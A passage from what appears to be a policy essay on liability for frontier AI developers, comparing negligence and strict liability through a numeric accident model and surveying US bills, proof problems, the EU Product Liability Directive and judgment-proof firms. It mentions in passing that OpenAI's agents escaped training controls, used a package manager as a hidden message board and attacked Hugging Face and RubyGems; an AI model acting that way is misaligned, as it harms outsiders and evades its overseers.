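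Under negligence, the developer takes basic precautions because spending $20 million spares it $100 million in expected damages, and it has no reason to spend more. Under strict liability, it also takes basic precautions because doing so reduces what it can expect to pay to $60 million, the lowest amount possible.

Both rules therefore lead to the best level of care, but different people bear the remaining losses. Under negligence, a developer that took basic precautions owes nothing, so outsiders bear the remaining $40 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer bears it.

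Negligence works this well only if courts know what the best precautions are and can tell whether the developer took them. Suppose a court mistakenly required thorough precautions. The developer would take them, because it would pay $45 million rather than the $60 million it would expect to pay with basic ones. This would waste $5 million. Setting the standard too low would do more damage. If courts treated taking no precautions as reasonable, the developer would take none, and the total cost would be $40 million higher than necessary. Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge the precautions, only how large the harm was and who caused it.

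### A safety method that courts do not yet require

The two rules give different results when a better precaution becomes available. Suppose a new method costs $5 million on top of basic care and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The cost of precautions rises to $25 million and expected harm falls to $20 million, so the total falls from $60 million to $45 million.

Under a negligence rule, the developer has no financial reason to use the method as long as courts regard basic care as enough. Its own costs would rise from $20 million to $25 million, and outsiders would get the whole benefit. Under strict liability, spending the extra $5 million would save it $20 million in expected damages.

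Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A victim could similarly argue that a careful developer would have spent the extra $5 million. But it is much harder to prove that a company should have invented something than that it should have bought an existing product, such as a radio. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that courts would find difficult to include in a negligence standard.

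This matters for frontier AI because the most valuable precautions may not have been developed yet. A negligence rule might even discourage a developer from looking for them. If the developer discovers the $5 million method, courts may eventually require it, which would raise the developer's costs. Under strict liability, the same discovery would save the developer $15 million a year.

Even strict liability gives a developer too little reason to do safety research if competitors can copy the results for free, because the developer saves nothing when its discovery prevents accidents caused by competitors' systems. Weil would use prizes, subsidies and government research to make up for this.

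### A system that is not worth its risk

Sometimes the best precaution is not to release a system. Suppose the system in the example is worth $50 million a year before precautions and harm, and the developer collects all of this value. With only basic care, precautions and expected harm total $60 million a year, so deploying the system would leave society $10 million a year worse off.

With no liability, the developer would release the system without precautions and keep the full $50 million, while outsiders bore $100 million of expected harm. Under negligence, it would take basic precautions and release the system, because it would still gain $30 million. Only strict liability would stop the release, because the developer would then expect to lose $10 million.

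The new method would change this result by making the total cost $45 million, which is $5 million less than the system is worth. A developer under strict liability would then release the system with the method in place.

Economists call this the difference between a company's care and its level of activity, meaning how often or on what scale it does something risky. Courts may ask whether a driver was speeding, but they rarely ask whether the trip was worth making. Shavell suggests that they would struggle to get the information to judge that. The panel at which Mehta spoke raised questions about whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment, monitored its agents and responded quickly enough, which are all questions about care. A court hearing a negligence claim would be much less likely to ask whether the training run was worth the risk that careful monitoring could not remove.

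This gap in negligence becomes more serious as the harm a company can expect to cause even when it is careful increases. The gap may be tolerable for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the decision to release it at all may matter more than any single safeguard.

### When the developer underestimates the risk

In the example so far, the developer knows the odds. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that irrational developers might go ahead despite liability. Such a developer can behave worse under strict liability than under negligence.

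Suppose the developer thinks every accident is a quarter as likely as it really is. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $25 million if it takes no precautions and $30 million if it takes basic ones, so it takes none. Under negligence, it still expects to pay $25 million with no precautions, but basic ones would free it from liability and cost only $20 million, so it takes them. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that knows the odds but expects victims to recover only a quarter of their losses, for example because many never sue.

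Because developers may misjudge risk, Weil proposes requiring those with potentially dangerous models to carry insurance, so that a more cautious company also examines the risk. Insurance can preserve the incentive to take care. According to Shavell, an insurer that can observe precautions will set its premium to match the expected harm. In the example, the developer would pay a premium of $100 million with no precautions and $40 million with basic ones, which gives it the same reason to be careful as if it paid the damages itself. If the insurer can't observe precautions, it will typically cover only part of the loss, and the incentive will be weaker.

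Victims can take precautions too. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records loses less in a malware attack, but it would have little financial reason to keep them if the developer always paid for all its losses. The usual remedy is to let the developer raise the victim's carelessness as a defence. Shavell shows that strict liability with this defence can lead both sides to take the right amount of care, although no liability rule can also get both sides' levels of activity right.

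### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already ignore fault when they judge an activity to be abnormally dangerous. Many of them use a test from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The second edition has courts consider how likely and how great the harm would be, how much reasonable care would reduce the risk, how common and valuable the activity is, and whether it is in an unsuitable place. The third edition requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

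The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier AI development meets the requirement about risk because, like blasting or storing explosives, it remains very risky even with safeguards. There is also no known method for making very capable systems safe, which supports the argument. But courts know from long experience what explosives do, while the claim that a particular model could cause a catastrophe is still largely a prediction. A judge might reasonably want more evidence before treating AI development like the use of explosives.

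Plaintiffs would find it harder to show that the activity is not in common usage. Only a few companies train frontier models, which makes the activity look unusual. However, the *Restatement*'s commentary treats transmitting electricity as common even if one company runs all the wires in a town, because most residents are connected to them. Chatbots are also very widely used. A plaintiff would do better to define the activity narrowly, for instance as training agents that can break into computers.

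Even if a court accepted that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, strict liability would apply only to the kind of harm that makes it so. The owner of a truck full of dynamite is strictly liable if the dynamite explodes, but not if the truck runs over a pedestrian. Similarly, a developer might be strictly liable when its model helps someone build a weapon, but not when the model gives bad tax advice.

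### Whether fault should matter

The strongest reasons for strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, are that negligence rules give developers too little reason to look for new safety methods and don't stop them from releasing systems whose dangers outweigh their benefits. Weil adds that under strict liability, a company expects to pay more when it creates more expected harm. He wants legislatures to establish strict liability in advance, because liability influences companies only if they expect it, and judges may take many years to settle the law.

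Critics of strict liability, including the law professor John McGinnis, object that it would deprive the public of useful AI and that courts know too little to apply it well.

The objection about public benefits is sound in principle. Suppose the $50 million system also brings $30 million of benefits to people who do not pay the developer, such as patients who recover sooner because of research done with it. The system is then worth $80 million to society and, with basic care, still has a total cost of $60 million, so releasing it would benefit society on balance. But under strict liability the developer would compare its own $50 million with the $60 million and would not release it.

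Weil replies that if AI has benefits for which developers are not paid, governments should subsidise those benefits directly. Excusing careful developers from paying for harm is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one. In the example, the developer does not have to pay for $40 million of expected harm under a negligence rule. This subsidy would be smaller for a safer system with the same public benefits, and might be larger for a more dangerous system with no public benefits.

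This is a good reply, but the government would have to know which systems deserve a subsidy and how large it should be. Weil doubts that regulators understand frontier AI well enough to write good rules, and the officials who award subsidies could have the same difficulty. Without subsidies, strict liability will keep some worthwhile systems off the market.

The objection about courts' knowledge is weaker against strict liability, which requires less technical judgement about precautions than negligence does. In a negligence case, a jury may have to decide whether a developer's tests were adequate by the standards of a field where experts disagree, a question it can skip under strict liability. Each case should therefore be simpler under strict liability, but Shavell expects more cases, so the total legal cost could be higher or lower.

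Courts can also get the amount of damages wrong, and this matters more under strict liability. Suppose juries regularly awarded $4 billion for $2 billion of harm. Under negligence, the developer would still take basic precautions and owe nothing. Under strict liability, its total expected cost would be $100 million with basic precautions and $85 million with thorough ones. It would choose thorough precautions, which are more than the harm justifies, and it would not release even a system that could earn it $80 million.

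Liability should therefore depend less on fault when more danger remains after reasonable care. The case for strict liability is stronger than that for negligence when frontier models cause severe harm to outsiders, provided that companies expect to pay. The advantages of strict liability are much smaller for everyday mistakes that known precautions can prevent, and may not justify the extra lawsuits.

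Neither rule gives a developer a reason to prevent harm for which courts award no damages. Weil's examples include political disinformation and election interference. He also accepts that a developer may be unable to stop hackers working for a powerful government from stealing its model, however much it would have to pay if they did.

### Harm to paying customers

The example is about outsiders, who have no dealings with the developer. Customers, by contrast, can refuse to buy a dangerous product or insist on a lower price.

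Suppose an AI bookkeeping service makes mistakes that cost the average customer $100 a year, and a safeguard costing $30 per customer would halve the losses. Customers who know this will pay up to $50 more for the safer version, so the company has a reason to add the safeguard even if nobody can sue. But if customers think the mistakes cost them only $20 a year, they will pay no more than $10 extra, and the company will leave out the safeguard. Shavell finds that liability adds nothing when customers understand the risks perfectly, but may be useful when they don't.

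Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell built on this point in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that market pressure and regulation already give the makers of many widely sold products good reasons to be careful, so the extra safety from liability may not justify its cost.

Their argument applies better to some AI customers than to others. A bank can test a model on its own work, compare it with competitors' models and negotiate the contract. Someone using a free chatbot can do little of this, and a child may not realise there is any danger. A free user also can't ask for a lower price, but they can stop using the product.

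Contracts are some evidence of how well this market is working. If business customers understood the risks and cared about them, developers might compete by promising to pay for their models' mistakes, but in their standard contracts they mostly refuse to. Customers may have knowingly accepted this in return for a lower price, but they may also have had no better offer or not have noticed the terms.

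Market pressure does not protect outsiders, such as the hospital attacked with AI-written malware. The developer's customer was the criminal, who may have preferred a model with weak safeguards. The economic case for liability is therefore strongest when the victim is an outsider.

### Bills that would create or widen liability

American legislators and campaigners have proposed several bills since 2025. They differ mainly in whose injuries they cover and whether a company that took reasonable care still has to pay.

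Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue their developers. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability.

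The bill's "strict liability" ground is narrower than its name suggests. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it covers products that are unreasonably dangerous or defective, so a victim would still have to show that something was wrong with the product. In a design claim, the victim would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. Developers would therefore have a reason to use the $5 million method in the example once it was available, because victims could point to it. If no better design existed, the bill would not necessarily stop a developer from releasing the $50 million system.

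A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system without permission or deliberately misused it. Otherwise it could usually ask the court to dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer was available and could pay. If the developer was unavailable or couldn't pay, the deployer might be held liable in its place and then have to try to recover the money, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would give deployers a reason to avoid developers with few assets.

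The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. This could help past victims, but it would not lead companies to take more care, because they cannot change what they have already done.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, contains similar claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that victims would not have to show an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

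The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its strict liability bill would declare frontier AI development an ultra-hazardous activity when it causes catastrophic harm, so courts would not have to apply the *Restatement*'s test. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would have to pay regardless of fault and could not argue that the model had acted on its own.

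The bill counts harm caused by a single event or added up over any 12 months. A series of attacks on hospitals might therefore qualify, even though California's SB 53 would probably not treat it as a catastrophe. For five years, a developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Deployers and users would be exempt from this new liability, but victims could still sue them under existing law.

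The bill fits the economic case for strict liability well, since it covers severe harm to anyone and places the cost on the companies best able to prevent it. Its main weakness is its threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as SB 53's, which would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The more modest companion bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would make frontier models products under existing state law and treat their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else had substantially altered the model. Victims would no longer have to argue that a model is a product, but under most states' laws they would still have to prove that it was defective.

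New Jersey's bill A5607 would make anyone who provides a chatbot liable for any injury to a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) explains that the state's current product liability law requires proof of a defect and gives manufacturers a defence if no practical alternative design existed. The bill does not make clear whether either rule would still apply. A state assembly committee approved it on 19 October 2026, but neither house had passed it by 10 November.

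A5607 is in some ways broader than the institute's strict liability bill, because it covers small injuries and small companies. A shop that puts a customer service chatbot on its website could be liable, even if it had no way to inspect the underlying model. The shop could do little to reduce the risk except choose another supplier. But A5607's strict liability provision protects only users. It would not help the hospital attacked with malware, although outsiders have the least protection from the market. The provision makes most sense for children and other users who cannot judge the danger themselves.

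Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This combination of strict liability and protection for third parties is close to what the accident model recommends.

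Hawley has since taken a different approach with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer liable for hacking by its agents if it knew or should have known that they could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. Requiring fault is easier to defend when liability is criminal, because few people would want to imprison an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution.

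| Proposal | Who would be liable | Whose harm it covers | Would reasonable care protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | People harmed by AI products | Often, because victims must show a defect |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Frontier developers | Anyone, if the harm is catastrophic | No |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Chatbot providers, including deployers | Users | No |
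| CLAIM Act | Developers | Third parties | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Victims of hacking | Yes |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Taken literally, Bessent's words would support strict liability, since he did not limit them to careless companies. But he and Sacks were defending existing law, under which a developer that has taken reasonable care will usually owe nothing.

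## Proving who caused the harm

In the accident model, a liable developer always pays. In practice, somebody has to notice the harm, find out which AI model contributed to it, and prove a case in court. Premise 3, that victims can sue and prove their case, is fairly likely to hold for a customer who has kept a record of what a chatbot told them, but much less likely to hold for outsiders, such as the hospital attacked with AI-written malware. This is a problem for supporters of liability, because the economic case for it is strongest when the victims are outsiders.

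### Noticing that AI was involved

Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim sees that money is missing but may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone who developed it. Experts can also be slow to find out. For example, researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents only afterwards.

The best evidence is often in the developer's own logs, which a private victim usually cannot demand without suing somebody first. If the criminal ran a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no logs of the crime. Incident reports to regulators could help victims, but the reports developers file under California's SB 53 are not public.

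### Tracing the harm to a model and a design choice

A plaintiff who has identified the model must still show that the injury would probably not have happened if the developer had been more careful. In American civil courts, "probably" means more likely than not, a standard that can give odd results when criminals can choose among several models.

Suppose criminals use one poorly guarded model to attack ten hospitals. With better safeguards, they would have used another model to do the same damage to six of the hospitals and given up on the other four, so the weak safeguards caused four of the attacks. If nobody can tell which four, each hospital can show only a 40% chance that better safeguards would have protected it, and all ten lose their lawsuits. If the weak safeguards had caused six of the attacks instead, all ten hospitals could win, and the developer would pay for four attacks that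 would have happened anyway.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. This worked for DES because every company used the same formula. AI models have different safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would charge a careful developer with many users more than a careless one with few.

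It can be just as hard to tell which decision caused the harm. If a medical app recommends a dangerous dose, the fault may lie in how the developer trained the model, how the deployer instructed it, or both, and the doctor might have caught the mistake.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Plaintiffs usually have to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Few people would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would use a package manager as a message board before attacking Hugging Face. But a court could still find the harm foreseeable, because developers had long warned that AI systems might break into computers.

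Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is flexible. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Two courts could therefore agree on what a developer knew and still disagree on whether it should be liable for the harm.

A developer's safety research can also become evidence against it, since a published test showing that a model helps with cyberattacks makes a later attack easier to foresee. This might tempt a company to test less, though ignorance is not a complete defence because negligence law also considers what a reasonable developer would have found out.

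### Guns, fertiliser and cockpit doors

American courts disagree about how far a manufacturer is liable for crimes that other people commit with its product. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), shooting victims and their relatives argued that gun makers had carelessly marketed handguns in ways that supplied criminals. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty of care. It was concerned about the large number of possible plaintiffs and the number of dealers, traffickers and criminals between a manufacturer and a shooting. Police had never found the gun used on one of the victims, and the court refused to divide his damages among manufacturers by market share.

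Connecticut's Supreme Court was more receptive in 2019, when it let relatives of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue Remington over how it had advertised its rifle. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. A 2005 act of Congress bars most lawsuits against gun makers over the criminal misuse of guns, but the relatives used its exception for companies that knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing. In 2025 the US Supreme Court relied on the act to reject Mexico's claim against American gun makers. Congress has given AI developers no comparable protection.

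Two terrorism cases are closer to the dispute over AI safeguards. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the alleged manufacturer of the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that it could have sold a version that would not explode. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 because the bombers' crime broke the link between the manufacturer and the deaths. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have built stronger cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hijackers had broken into cockpits before, and the judge thought a crash was a foreseeable result.

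Frontier developers' position looks more like Boeing's when a model's safeguards fail. Like a cockpit door, the safeguards are partly meant to stop criminals, and developers regularly report criminals' attempts to get past them. Their position is closer to a fertiliser maker's when a model gives a criminal only ordinary help, such as tidying up code. Some judges may reject both kinds of claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have shielded manufacturers partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy or too hard to administer.

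### When only a quarter of the harm leads to payment

These obstacles affect prevention as well as compensation. Suppose the developer in the accident example is strictly liable, but only one harm in four leads to payment.

| Precautions | Developer's expected cost if it always pays | If it pays for one harm in four | If it pays four times the loss for one harm in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $25 million | $100 million |
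| Basic | $60 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Thorough | $65 million | $50 million | $65 million |

The developer now does best by taking no precautions, because basic ones cost $20 million and save it only $15 million in damages. It will take basic precautions only if it has to pay for more than a third of the harm.

Under a negligence rule, basic precautions are worth their cost to the developer if more than a fifth of the harm leads to payment. But victims must also prove carelessness, and fewer of them will succeed. If that halved the share of harm that leads to payment, from a quarter to an eighth, a developer that took no precautions would expect to pay only $12.5 million, so it would again take none.

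The last column shows the remedy that the economists Polinsky and Shavell recommended in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If only one harm in four leads to payment, courts should award four times the loss. The developer then expects to pay as much as if every victim had collected, so basic precautions are again its cheapest choice.

In the example, that means adding punitive damages of three times the loss. The US Supreme Court has suggested that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the loss, and that harm which is hard to detect can justify a higher ratio. The main legal obstacle is that most states reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorise the multiplier.

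A court would also have to know how much harm goes uncompensated, and nobody counts the victims who never found out that AI was involved. If half the harm led to payment and courts still multiplied damages by four, the developer would expect to pay twice the harm it caused and would take more precautions than the harm justifies. The right multiplier also varies with the kind of accident. A hospital will notice if all its computers fail at once, but most victims of AI-written scams may never connect their loss to a model.

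### How mock jurors divide the blame

A victim whose case reaches a jury may still recover little if the jurors put most of the blame on someone with no money. The jurors may also blame the victim, which reduces the award in most states and can bar it in some.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 Americans, recruited online to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system that later leaked it. Nguyen and colleagues treated the company behind the AI system as a single deployer because they expect developers and deployers to settle their shares of liability by contract.

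Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided 100% of the fault among the other three. In a final round, the researchers randomly assigned them to learn different rules on who pays, and an on-screen calculator showed what their percentages would mean in dollars.

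About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. In the second round, they could no longer blame it, and many did not transfer its share to the company that deployed it. One participant had given the victim 10% of the blame, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. This person then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

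In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The figure falls to 27% after allowing for participants who only scaled up everyone's percentage, and this is the better measure of misplaced blame. Some of that 27% may reflect participants changing their minds, since the experiment had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list.

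Nguyen and colleagues argue that joint and several liability should apply when a careless deployer and a careless user cause the same harm. Suppose the victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 19% of the fault on the victim, 80% on a user with no money and 1% on the deployer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim collects $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $81,000 from the deployer.

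Under such a rule, sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for the richest defendant, but the experiment found no clear sign of this. Learning about joint and several liability raised the share of answers that put at least 1% of the fault on the deployer by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +7.5). An effect of several points is therefore still possible, and real jurors would also hear lawyers and argue with one another.

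The proposal would not help victims who themselves bear the AI system's share of the blame, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. It would also be harsh on a small company that was 1% at fault but had to pay for nearly all the harm. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this might slow smaller firms down, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

### AB 316 and other help with proof

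Lawmakers can make a case easier to prove by removing a defence, by making the defendant hand over evidence, or by having courts presume a fact unless the defendant disproves it.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, a company sued in California could not escape liability by arguing that the agents had acted on their own. But companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so the hospital would have to prove everything it had to prove before.

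Once a lawsuit is under way, American plaintiffs can already demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Presumptions help them less. Courts let a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. But careful developers' models also make mistakes, so a bad output alone is weak evidence of negligence.

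### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service from 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

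Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, this includes software that people use over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

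Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that printing dangerous advice about treating pain with horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also just information. The victim would reply that the software produced the advice, and courts will have to decide which description fits better.

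Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and damage to data, unless the data is used even partly for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The patient in the malware example could therefore bring a claim, but the hospital could not.

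The rules on evidence address the problem of proof most directly. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents that it has to compile for the purpose. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
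- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The European Union specifies in the recitals that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

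A criminal's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. The outcome is less clear when the criminal is the user. The patient in the malware example would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because it helps people commit crimes, and a developer could answer that courts should not judge a product's safety by its use in crime.

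The directive makes companies liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, and their contracts cannot limit what they owe the injured person. The $100 caps in developers' consumer terms would therefore not apply to these claims. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

Developers still have a potentially important defence against liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. The defence does not cover known weaknesses, even ones the developer cannot fix. Every frontier developer knows that users can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards with certain prompts, so it would struggle to argue that this weakness was undiscoverable.

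Free and open-source software is exempt if developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for researchers would probably qualify. A company that builds the model into a commercial product would be liable for its defects. A developer that publishes model weights to promote its paid services might have trouble showing that it acted non-commercially.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

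A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. All 27 member states are supposed to have theirs in place by 9 December, but few will. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany has since published its act. In Ireland, the responsible department has said it will meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that no draft law had appeared.

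A victim usually cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will have to keep applying the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can. AI systems already on the market stay under the old rules everywhere, although a substantially updated system can count as a new product.

National versions also differ, even though the directive is meant to create uniform rules. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty a claimant must show, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. In Germany, courts will be able to order evidence from suppliers and other third parties as well as the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). An independent expert can assess which material is secret, and at first only the other side's lawyers can see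 it.

German industry asked for stronger protection of trade secrets, while consumer groups wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. According to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for that right because companies that expect a disclosure order will often show their evidence early to discourage a hopeless claim. This is plausible when the evidence clears the company, but a company with damaging evidence has less reason to volunteer it. A victim who does not know which model caused the harm also does not know which company to ask.

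The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for cases that the new directive does not cover. The proposal was meant to help people who sue over a company's fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

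In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. Businesses such as the hospital, and people who suffer discrimination, must therefore rely on other laws, mostly national ones, which give them no special help in proving what an AI system did.

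The United Kingdom may follow the EU on software liability. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products under British strict liability law, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

Better rules of evidence cannot help with harms for which courts award no damages, such as election interference. Suppose people use a model to spread large numbers of convincing false stories during an election. A voter who believed one would have no physical injury or property damage to sue over. The losing candidate has a more definite loss, but would have to show that the stories changed the result and that the developer owed candidates a duty to prevent it.

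In the accident example, going from basic to thorough precautions costs $5 million more than the harm it prevents. If thorough precautions also prevented $10 million of damage to elections, they would be worth taking. But the developer would still choose basic precautions, even if it were strictly liable and every injured person collected in full. Courts cannot correct this by multiplying damages, because nobody receives any damages for the harm to elections.

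Pressure on competitors raises a similar problem. If a developer skips safety tests and a rival does the same to keep up, people injured by the rival's model may be able to sue the rival. They will hardly ever be able to sue the first developer, because the rival made its own decision and nobody could prove that it would otherwise have run the tests.

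## Harm larger than a company can pay for

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the company has. Premise 4 of the argument for liability, that companies can pay what they owe, is false when the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company has less reason to prevent an accident if it couldn't pay for all the harm. A company with $300 million would lose the same amount to a $2 billion claim as to a $300 million claim, because either would take everything it has.

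### A developer with $300 million to lose

In the accident example, the chance of an accident that causes $2 billion of harm is 5% if the company takes no precautions, 2% if it takes basic ones, which cost $20 million, and 1% if it takes thorough ones, which cost $45 million. Basic precautions are best for society.

Suppose the developer is strictly liable but has only $300 million to lose. With no precautions, it has a 5% chance of losing $300 million, an expected loss of $15 million. Basic precautions reduce the expected loss to $6 million but cost $20 million, for a total of $26 million. With thorough precautions, the total is $48 million. The developer therefore takes no precautions, and outsiders face $85 million of uncompensated expected harm.

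| Precautions | Strict liability, able to pay in full | Strict liability, $300 million to lose | Strict liability, $500 million to lose | Negligence, $500 million to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $15 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $26 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Thorough | $65 million | $48 million | $50 million | $45 million |

A developer with $500 million to lose also takes no precautions under strict liability, but it takes basic ones under negligence. Under strict liability, basic precautions only lower its chance of losing everything from 5% to 2%, which is worth $15 million. Under negligence, they free it from liability, which is worth $25 million. In this example, negligence leads a developer to take basic precautions once it has more than $400 million to lose, while strict liability does so only above about $667 million.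 The case for preferring strict liability is therefore weaker for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

The developer may also release a system that it should have withheld. If the system is worth $50 million a year and the developer has $300 million to lose, it will release the system without precautions and expect to gain $35 million. Society as a whole will be $50 million worse off.

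### A bond requirement for Texas oil producers

Some of the best evidence that companies behave this way comes from oil and gas production in Texas, where most producers are small. An exhausted well can pollute groundwater unless someone plugs it with cement. A producer with little money can avoid that expense by going out of business and leaving the state with an "orphan" well. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that during 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect about two thirds of the fines it imposed on oil and gas companies, mostly because the companies had closed and had no assets.

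A law passed in 2001 required every producer to hold a bond. Nearly all the producers that complied bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer went bankrupt and left environmental damage. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of that amount a year, or $250 to $625, but could charge 10% to 15% or more if a producer was financially weak or had a poor safety record.

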